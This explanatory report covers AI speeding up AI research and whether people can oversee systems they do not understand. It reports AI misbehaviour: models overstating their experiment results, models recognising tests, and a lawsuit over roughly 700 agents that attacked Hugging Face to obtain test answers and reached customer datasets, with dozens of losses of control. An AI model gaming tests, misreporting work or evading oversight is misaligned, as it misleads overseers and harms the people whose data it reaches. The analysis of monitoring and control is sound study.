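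A similar dispute concerns OpenAI's pretraining loss, which Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found had been falling about seven times as fast since February. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw attributes the speedup to human work. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In gw's view, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied the ideas its staff had accumulated, and then used the computing power that had built up in the meantime.

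That could explain the sudden change in February, but it is less convincing for the latest models. When OpenAI's interviewees discussed ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited people with them. But they said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights into pretraining for GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later. AI seems to have begun contributing ideas as well as labor, though the interviews do not show how much.

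The evidence that AI speeds up AI research is strong, although METR's estimate of a doubling is only its best guess. Many experts had expected a smaller speed-up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial one.

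### Whether AI can invent methods and choose questions

Doing all of AI research takes much more than finishing tasks that somebody else has set. Epoch AI divides the work into six main categories and more than 60 tasks, from deciding what to study to reporting the findings, and rates each task from 0 to 5 by how far AI can automate it. OpenAI used the same six categories to classify what its agents do. The agents do some work in all six, but the small share of planning shows that they are far from doing all of it.

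In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI tested one of the hardest parts of AI research by asking models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. A good method can make training substantially faster. In October 2024, for example, a new method called Muon cut the record time for training a small language model in a public contest from 31.4 minutes to 24.9.

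The models spent thousands of dollars on experiments, but GPT-5.6 Sol achieved only 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Their write-ups also overstated the results, so a laboratory relying on them would have adopted methods that barely worked. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. Since these models already knew of the human method, their results do not show whether they could have invented it.

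In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could carry out a whole research project. They gave the agents the central questions of two papers, six days, and thousands of dollars of computing power. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents did all of the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors judged the results and rejected both.

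Two projects are too few to estimate a success rate, and authors might prefer their own approach to an equally good alternative. But the design tests something ordinary benchmarks leave out, since researchers often have to decide what is worth measuring and a benchmark fixes that in advance. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that progress on narrow, easily checked tasks has led people to think full automation is closer than it is.

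AI does much better when that decision has already been made. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents at Anthropic try to reduce ten measurable failures in small open models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

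This is a real research result, and it is encouraging because it suggests that AI could speed up safety work too. But "well-characterized" is an important condition. The researchers had chosen the failures and found ways to measure them before the agents started, so their list would not include a deception that nobody had thought to measure.

A clear measure of success doesn't fully explain the difference, though, because Epoch AI's task also had one. The models failed at that task because it required a new and better method, not just many variations of familiar ones. Perhaps the alignment failures were easier to fix with existing techniques. Agents can outdo experts on some research problems and fall far short of them on others, even when the results of both can be scored.

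### The work that remains

The tasks that AI can't do limit how much it can speed up research. Suppose a project has 100 tasks of equal length. If agents did 46 of them in no time and people did the other 54 at their usual speed, the project would take 54% as long, so research would go at most 1 ÷ 0.54, or about 1.85, times as fast. Making the agents faster or cleverer at those 46 tasks would not help, because they already take no time.

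Under Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, the work that AI does not automate limits how much it can speed up the whole. If AI automates a share p of the work, the greatest possible speed-up is 1 ÷ (1 − p). Automating 90% of the work allows a speed-up of 10 times, and 99% allows 100 times. Much of the possible gain therefore comes from the last few tasks, which are likely to be the hardest to automate.

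The limit of 1.85 is close to METR's 1.9 only by coincidence. OpenAI's 46% is a success rate on tasks that researchers chose to delegate, and the researchers probably kept many of the hardest tasks for themselves. Somebody also has to check the agents' work, and if checking took a quarter as long as doing each task by hand, the speed-up in the example would fall from 1.85 to about 1.5.

However, the calculation assumes that researchers keep doing the same tasks. Cheap agents also let them run experiments they would never have had time for. The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August, although the company also had much more computing power than in 2025. Extra experiments can make up for some lack of judgment, since a researcher who can test 50 ideas has less need to know in advance which one is best.

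OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration at Anthropic within the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis, so outsiders can't tell which bottlenecks METR considered or why it dismissed them.

### Whether the gains compound

If AI did eventually take over all the tasks, research could still slow down, because ideas get harder to find. Economists have a simple model for this. Let A be the capability of AI and R the amount of research effort. Then

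growth rate of A = c × R^λ ÷ A^β

where c is a constant and the sign ^ means "to the power of". The exponent λ is the return to research effort. It is usually below 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the effort makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as capability improves. If β is 0.5, doubling A cuts the growth rate by about 29% unless research effort increases.

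While people do the research, R depends on how many the laboratory hires. If AI does all of it and the number of chips stays the same, R grows in step with A, and the formula becomes

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, each gain in capability makes the next one come faster. If β is larger, progress continues but slows. The table shows both cases with λ at 0.6, assuming a tenfold gain would take 12 months at the initial growth rate.

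| | β = 0.5 | β = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate after a tenfold gain | about 1.26 times the initial rate | about 0.71 times the initial rate |
| First tenfold gain | 10.7 months | 14.3 months |
| Second tenfold gain | 8.5 months | 20.2 months |
| Third tenfold gain | 6.8 months | 28.6 months |

A modest difference in β therefore determines whether the loop speeds up or slows down. Even in the slower case, capability grows a thousandfold in a little over five years, which could be too fast for people to manage.

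Researchers have mostly estimated the ratio λ ÷ β, because it is hard to measure the two separately. A ratio above 1 means that progress speeds up. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and three other economists found that keeping up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. OpenAI cited this finding in a January 2026 report on AI in science. The number of transistors on a chip rose roughly a millionfold over the period the economists studied. Since a million to the power 0.21 is about 18, β was about a fifth of λ, and the ratio was about 5. For the whole American economy, they found that ideas had become harder to find so quickly that the ratio was only about a third.

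Estimates for software lie between these. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, put the ratio at about 0.8 for Stockfish, a chess program, which matches the slower case in the table. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, used a median of 1.2 for AI software, as in the faster case. But their range was 0.4 to 3.6, so they could not tell whether progress would speed up.

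In the faster case, each tenfold gain takes about four fifths as long as the one before, so the model implies infinite capability after about four years and four months. Some limit that the model leaves out would have to slow progress before then. The most likely one is computing power, because a laboratory can't copy chips the way it copies software.

This limit would be looser if more thinking could replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate whether it can, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, researchers and computing power could easily replace each other, so a shortage of chips would do little to slow an automated laboratory. But when they accounted for the growing size of leading models, they found that researchers and chips had to grow together,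 and millions of automated researchers would mostly be waiting for experiments to finish.

An episode at OpenAI in August suggests that chips are already scarce. After the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, the computing power allocated to Astra-class experiments fell by 59.2% in a week. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power, so researchers evidently had plenty of other experiments ready to run.

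Better methods can partly make up for the shortage of chips, because a laboratory that halves the computing power an experiment needs can run twice as many on the same chips. METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration at Anthropic. Chips therefore limit how far a loop of AI improving AI could go, but they do not rule out several years' worth of progress in a single year. The claim that gains will compound is unproven, mainly because nobody knows the exponents well enough.

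### Forecasts of when

Forecasts of AI's progress range from 2027 to 2050, partly because they concern different events. Jakub Pachocki, whose proposal for common limits relies on measuring pretraining, thinks AI could contribute to a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027, according to Lorica. OpenAI's goal for March 2028 is an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extended the trend in Anthropic's figures for the share of research that Claude leads.

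In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) asked the much broader question of when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming that this happens before 2100. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record of predicting world events.

| Forecast or goal | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
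| Pachocki | Breakthroughs in training, with AI's help | As early as 2027 |
| Todd | Claude leads Anthropic's research | Mid-2027 |
| Todd | AI research is close to fully automated | Plausibly by the end of 2027 |
| OpenAI | An automated researcher under supervision | March 2028 |
| Superforecasters | AI beats top professionals in every such occupation | 2047 (median) |
| Experts | AI beats top professionals in every such occupation | 2050 (median) |

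Pachocki could be right about 2027 even if people still did most of the research. Faster progress in pretraining might also improve capability less than expected. OpenAI's pretraining loss has departed sharply from its old trend, but two broad measures of capability have not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning.

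Todd's dates assume that the last tasks will be about as easy to automate as the first, which Amdahl's law gives reason to doubt. OpenAI's date is a target, and the company gains from optimism, although it did meet its September goal. The forecasting company FutureSearch is more cautious about Google DeepMind. In October it gave about a 30% chance that DeepMind would report crossing its own threshold for automated AI research by late 2027.

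The later dates deserve some scepticism too. The Forecasting Research Institute polled its panel in April and May, before METR began its study of Anthropic. An older survey also seems to have been too cautious about near-term progress. According to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, almost 3,000 AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave AI a 50% chance of being able to download and fine-tune an open language model by itself by 2028. The agents that reduced alignment failures in small open models this summer suggest that AI gained this ability sooner. In the same survey, the date for AI that could do every job better and more cheaply than people was 2047.

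AI could automate its own research long before it masters every profession, since a laboratory has far more data on AI experiments than on, for example, labor negotiations. But a 20-year gap would be surprising if the gains compounded, because automated researchers could also work on AI for law, medicine and management. If OpenAI meets its goal in 2028 and the panel is still right about the late 2040s, either progress will have slowed as ideas and chips ran short, or much of what professionals do will have been impossible for AI to learn through laboratory research.

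## Can people supervise what they do not understand?

If AI takes over more of AI research, people will have to supervise much work that they can't follow in detail. Mathematicians are already in this position with the Riemann hypothesis, since they have excellent reasons to believe a proof that none of them has read in full.

### Checking without understanding

People can often check an answer without knowing how anyone found it. Finding the two primes that multiply to give 8,051 takes a while by hand, but someone given 83 and 97 can check them in a minute by multiplying. The check works whether the person who suggested those numbers was brilliant, lucky or dishonest.

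In *Proof in the time of machines* (2023), the number theorist Andrew Granville expected mathematicians to use proof checkers as "black boxes", trusting the results without understanding what the checkers do. Mathematicians can trust the result for the Riemann proof because people had already written an exact statement of the hypothesis for the checkers to use.

The claim "this system will do no harm" can't yet be checked in the same way, because there is no agreed, exact statement of it. Suppose an AI controls a pump that gives hospital patients a painkiller. Engineers could prove that the pump's software never delivers more than 5 milliliters an hour, but to prove that the pump never harms a patient, they would first need an exact definition of harm. Five milliliters an hour may be too much for a frail patient, while a lower dose may leave another in agony, and doctors may disagree about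 which risk to take with someone who is dying. The definition would have to settle such disagreements in advance, for every situation the AI might face.

Even an exact rule can fail when the world differs from the description in the proof. Proofs about prime numbers avoid this problem because they don't depend on sensors. But if a faulty sensor reports a flow of 3 milliliters when the true flow is 6, the patient gets too much even though the theorem about the software is true.

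*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) describes a partial solution. A separate program, the judge, checks each of the AI's outputs before it takes effect, and the system replaces any output the judge rejects with a harmless one. A judge that rejected any rate above 5 milliliters would keep the pump's instructions within the limit even if nobody understood how the AI chose its doses.

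People can therefore supervise a system they don't understand, as long as they can define the danger. Melo and colleagues say that defining the judge is the main practical difficulty. A judge that checked only the hourly rate would approve 5 milliliters every hour for a week, even if the total were dangerous. Engineers could add a weekly limit, but only if someone had recognized the need for one.

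### The claim that control is impossible

In April 2026, news reports described a more fundamental obstacle. RBC-Ukraine's *AI uprising inevitable?* (2026) reported that researchers from Oxford and other centers had found full control over superintelligence logically impossible. The Oxford connection is looser than this suggests, because it comes through organizations such as Oxford Immune Algorithmics, which the researchers' paper places in London.

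Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) say they have proved that perfect alignment and full control are mathematically impossible for sufficiently general AI. They rely on Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem and on the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable in 1936. Their paper, *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, appeared in *PNAS Nexus* on 14 April.

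The halting problem is to tell whether a program will eventually stop or run forever. A program that counts to ten stops, and one that keeps adding 1 never does. Turing wanted to know whether a single method could give the right answer for every program. Suppose there were a checker that could. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code, then runs forever if the checker predicts it will stop and stops if the checker predicts it will run forever. The checker is wrong about this program either way, so no checker can be right about every program.

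Melo and colleagues compare this to a library catalog that lists whether each book will have a sequel. An author who reads the entry for her own book can always make it wrong, by retiring if it lists a sequel and writing one if it doesn't.

Rice's theorem extends the result to almost every question about what programs do, such as whether a program will ever reveal a password. A programmer can change any program so that it prints nothing while it runs and prints the password at the end. The changed program reveals the password only if the original stops. A checker that could always tell whether a program will reveal the password would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

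The same argument works if the final instruction does something worse than print a password. Even if everyone agreed on an exact definition of harm, no method could correctly determine for every possible program whether it would do harm.

### What the theorems leave open

These theorems rule out a method that works for every program, but people can still find the answer for a particular one. For example, a program could go through the whole numbers from 2,657 upward, count the primes up to each, and stop if the error in the standard estimate ever reaches Schoenfeld's limit. Until November, nobody knew whether this program would stop. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that it would run forever on a computer with unlimited memory.

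A safety inspector could also refuse to approve anything without a proof. Suppose 100 companies each submit a design. Sixty designs have a valid proof of safety, 10 are dangerous, and 30 are harmless but have no proof. The inspector would approve the 60 and reject the rest, including the 30 harmless ones, but would approve no dangerous design, provided the definition of safety was right. Lean works in much the same way. It can't determine the truth or falsity of every conjecture, but it accepts only theorems that come with a valid proof.

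Melo and colleagues stress that the impossibility applies to "arbitrary" programs. Designers could start with components that have a proven property and combine them only in ways that preserve it. Laboratories instead train their leading models first and test them afterward.

An ordinary neural network also does a fixed amount of calculation for each output, so the calculation always stops. RBC-Ukraine's statement that nobody can predict a highly intelligent model's next step is therefore misleading. Anyone with a copy of the model can run it to calculate the probability of each possible next token. Predicting what an agent will do over thousands of steps is much harder, because the outcome also depends on the websites and people it encounters.

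In theory, a question about how such a network behaves on inputs of a fixed size is decidable, because somebody could test every input. But a message of 100 characters takes up 800 bits, and the number of possible 800-bit messages has 241 digits, which is too many for any computer to test.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) makes a stronger argument, about a single system that can run any program. If an agent runs whatever file a user sends, nobody can certify its behavior for all inputs, because nobody can certify the behavior of all files. Its designers could still restrict which files it runs, how long they run, and what they can access. The paper also uses Gödel's theorem to argue that a system might be safe even if its safety can't be proved from a given set of axioms. This does not show that any particular AI is such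 a system.

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues call misalignment inevitable, which is a stronger claim than undecidability alone supports. Rice's theorem applies to spreadsheet software too, but that doesn't mean spreadsheets must eventually misbehave. Their practical advice is milder than the headlines. They think human misuse is the main risk, because AI is unlikely to develop an intent to harm humanity by itself. They recommend having many AI agents with different goals keep one another in check, because a central controller would itself be an agent that nobody could fully control.

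Alexandr Wang's warning does not depend on the theorems, so finding a flaw in the *PNAS Nexus* paper would not answer it. He doubts for practical reasons that people could control a vastly superior system. Even a perfect method of judging programs would be little help if it took ten years to judge each model and laboratories released a new one every month. Wang also can't use the theorems to show that control will fail, because they apply equally to the software of the 1950s, which people could control by switching off the computer. Similarly, airlines manage pilots without any proof of how they will behave.

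### Understanding a design before relying on it

Amit Sahai, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, wants communities of people to understand AI's most important designs before anyone relies on them. He made the argument in September on Terence Tao's blog, in *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians* (Sahai, 2026). Tao gave him feedback, but Sahai describes the opinions as entirely his own.

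Sahai imagines an AI that designs a one-terawatt fusion power plant, with about the output of 1,000 large nuclear reactors. The design uses principles that no person has thought of, and robots are ready to build it. Before approving it, people would need to know how to contain a failure, what would happen to the energy inside the plant when it shut down, and whether the materials would behave as expected. They would have no experience with similar plants.

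Sahai doesn't want people to repeat by hand what AI can do more reliably, including proving mathematical guarantees. He argues that "a theorem can only exist within a model". An AI might prove that the reactor wall will withstand the heat if the metal ages according to certain equations. If the real metal ages faster, the wall can fail even if the proof is correct. So somebody has to understand the equations, the experiments that support them, and how uncertain they are. Sahai proposes a "deployable intellectual reserve" of mathematically trained people whom society could call on for this work.

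AI could also assess the equations and decide whether to build the plant. Sahai calls this a serious position, but he objects that enormous decisions would then rest on reasons no human community understands. That is a loss for anyone who values human agency, even if the AI is always right. The safety case for human involvement is less certain, because it depends on whether people would catch errors that other AI systems missed. Sahai accepts that human involvement does not automatically improve a technical decision.

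The amount of work is another difficulty. Sahai imagines research groups spending a term or a year on one set of AI's ideas. If each problem took a group a year, the 372 problems in OpenAI's October release would occupy 372 groups for that year, and that was one release from one company. People would have to choose which results were important enough to study. That may be manageable at first, because few of those results will ever be used to run something like a power plant.

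The mathematician Po-Shen Loh (2026) would instead limit the pace of AI. In *Why Do We Need Human Mathematicians Anymore?*, he compares AI to a car, which can safely go faster than people can run but not faster than they can steer. He notes that no species has ever handed control to a less capable one, and concludes that people must keep steering in every field.

In September, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, wrote to its president about the existential risk from AI. *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* (Green, 2026) argued that mathematicians can see, without relying on AI companies, that the speed of development is alarming. Tao publicly supported the letter but could not sign it because he had worked with the AI industry. The signatories are well placed to judge how quickly AI is improving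 at mathematics, but that does not make them experts on whether people can control it.

Competition could make people less willing to wait until they understand a technology before using it. Suppose two countries receive the fusion design. One studies it for two years, while the other builds the plant at once and sells cheap electricity. If the plant works, the careful country has paid for two years of expensive power and seems to have gained nothing. After a few such successes, not many governments would want to wait. AI companies are under similar pressure, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

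People may also check less carefully as they get used to AI. The report cites a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people working with AI suggestions were less likely to correct wrong ones if doing so took extra effort or if they viewed AI favorably. In another study, clinicians were about 6% worse at detecting tumors without AI after several months of working with it. This is one study of one skill, but if the same happens elsewhere, people who rely on AI will gradually lose the knowledge they need to check it.

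A law could relieve much of the commercial pressure by making every company wait, as governments do when they license nuclear plants. Sahai's fusion plant may be one of the easier cases to regulate, because it would be huge, slow to build and impossible to hide. An AI laboratory, however, can adopt a new training method overnight, and outsiders may not hear about it for months. Jakub Pachocki's proposal would apply a similar rule to this much less visible work, by having laboratories stop at a limit until they can monitor AI better.

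### How dangerous current systems are

In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that AI systems could not yet cause loss of control, but it found early signs of the abilities needed. For loss of control to happen, a system would need the ability to undermine human control and a tendency to use that ability, and people would have to deploy it somewhere that gave it the opportunity.

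The experts found that agents still failed at long tasks and lost track of their progress. But the length of task they could manage had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, it would have grown to about 2.7 times its February level by December. The experts also found that developers could not give robust, quantifiable assurances that a system would not behave harmfully. Models had begun to recognize when somebody was testing them, so good behavior in a test had become weaker evidence of good behavior outside tests.

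*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, from August, also found that evidence of such abilities is growing but that the abilities are still insufficient. It cites the February report for that conclusion, so it should not count as a fully independent second opinion.

In September, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gave the estimate that CBS News put in its headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, but he considers current models low-risk. According to TMTPost's *Anthropic研究员称AI未来十年“灭绝人类”概率超10%*, he worries that recursive self-improvement could produce a superintelligence, which nobody yet knows how to align.

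The two judgments are compatible because they concern different systems. Someone who thought today's models were harmless would still put the overall risk at 12.5% if they saw a 50% chance of superintelligence within ten years and a 25% chance that it would then kill everyone. These figures are illustrative, not Hubinger's, and Axios noted that no scientific method exists for calculating such odds. News reports also differ on what Hubinger's own number means. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, presents it as the risk without proper safeguards, whereas TMTPost does not mention that condition. If Maxwell is right, Hubinger's overall estimate could be lower.

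Current systems do not always stay under supervision, even if they are described as "low-risk". On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test, and found that they had accessed five customer datasets.

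California Attorney General Bonta writes in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that, by OpenAI's account, the company learned what had happened only when Hugging Face told it days later. He also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents.

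Bonta uses "lost control" more loosely than the February report, which reserves "loss of control" for cases where regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. OpenAI regained control after the July attack. But people can't stop an agent while they don't know what it is doing, and a more capable group of agents could do far more damage in two and a half days.

Bonta rejects the idea that "rogue" machines were to blame for the attack. He calls it "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. If he is right, ordinary care could have prevented it, even without a better understanding of the models. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified.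 That reply may be fair to OpenAI, but it offers little reassurance about the other laboratories. The company also said it had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

The suit relies on the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance, as the four nonprofits' suit did four days earlier. Bonta has an advantage over them because the state does not have to show it lost money or property. He is asking for $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its operating company. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each, the total would be only $400,000. It could be far higher if the court counted every customer OpenAI misled. The state also wants any profits from the alleged practices and an order to stop them.

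That order could matter more than the money, but it would be difficult to write. OpenAI expects its current monitoring methods to become less effective as models improve, and Boone reports that Bonta cites OpenAI research that found more capable models harder to supervise. If a judge required OpenAI to use today's methods, the order might soon be out of date. The judge could instead require a result, such as detecting within an hour any agent that leaves its test environment, and make OpenAI prove regularly that it can do this.
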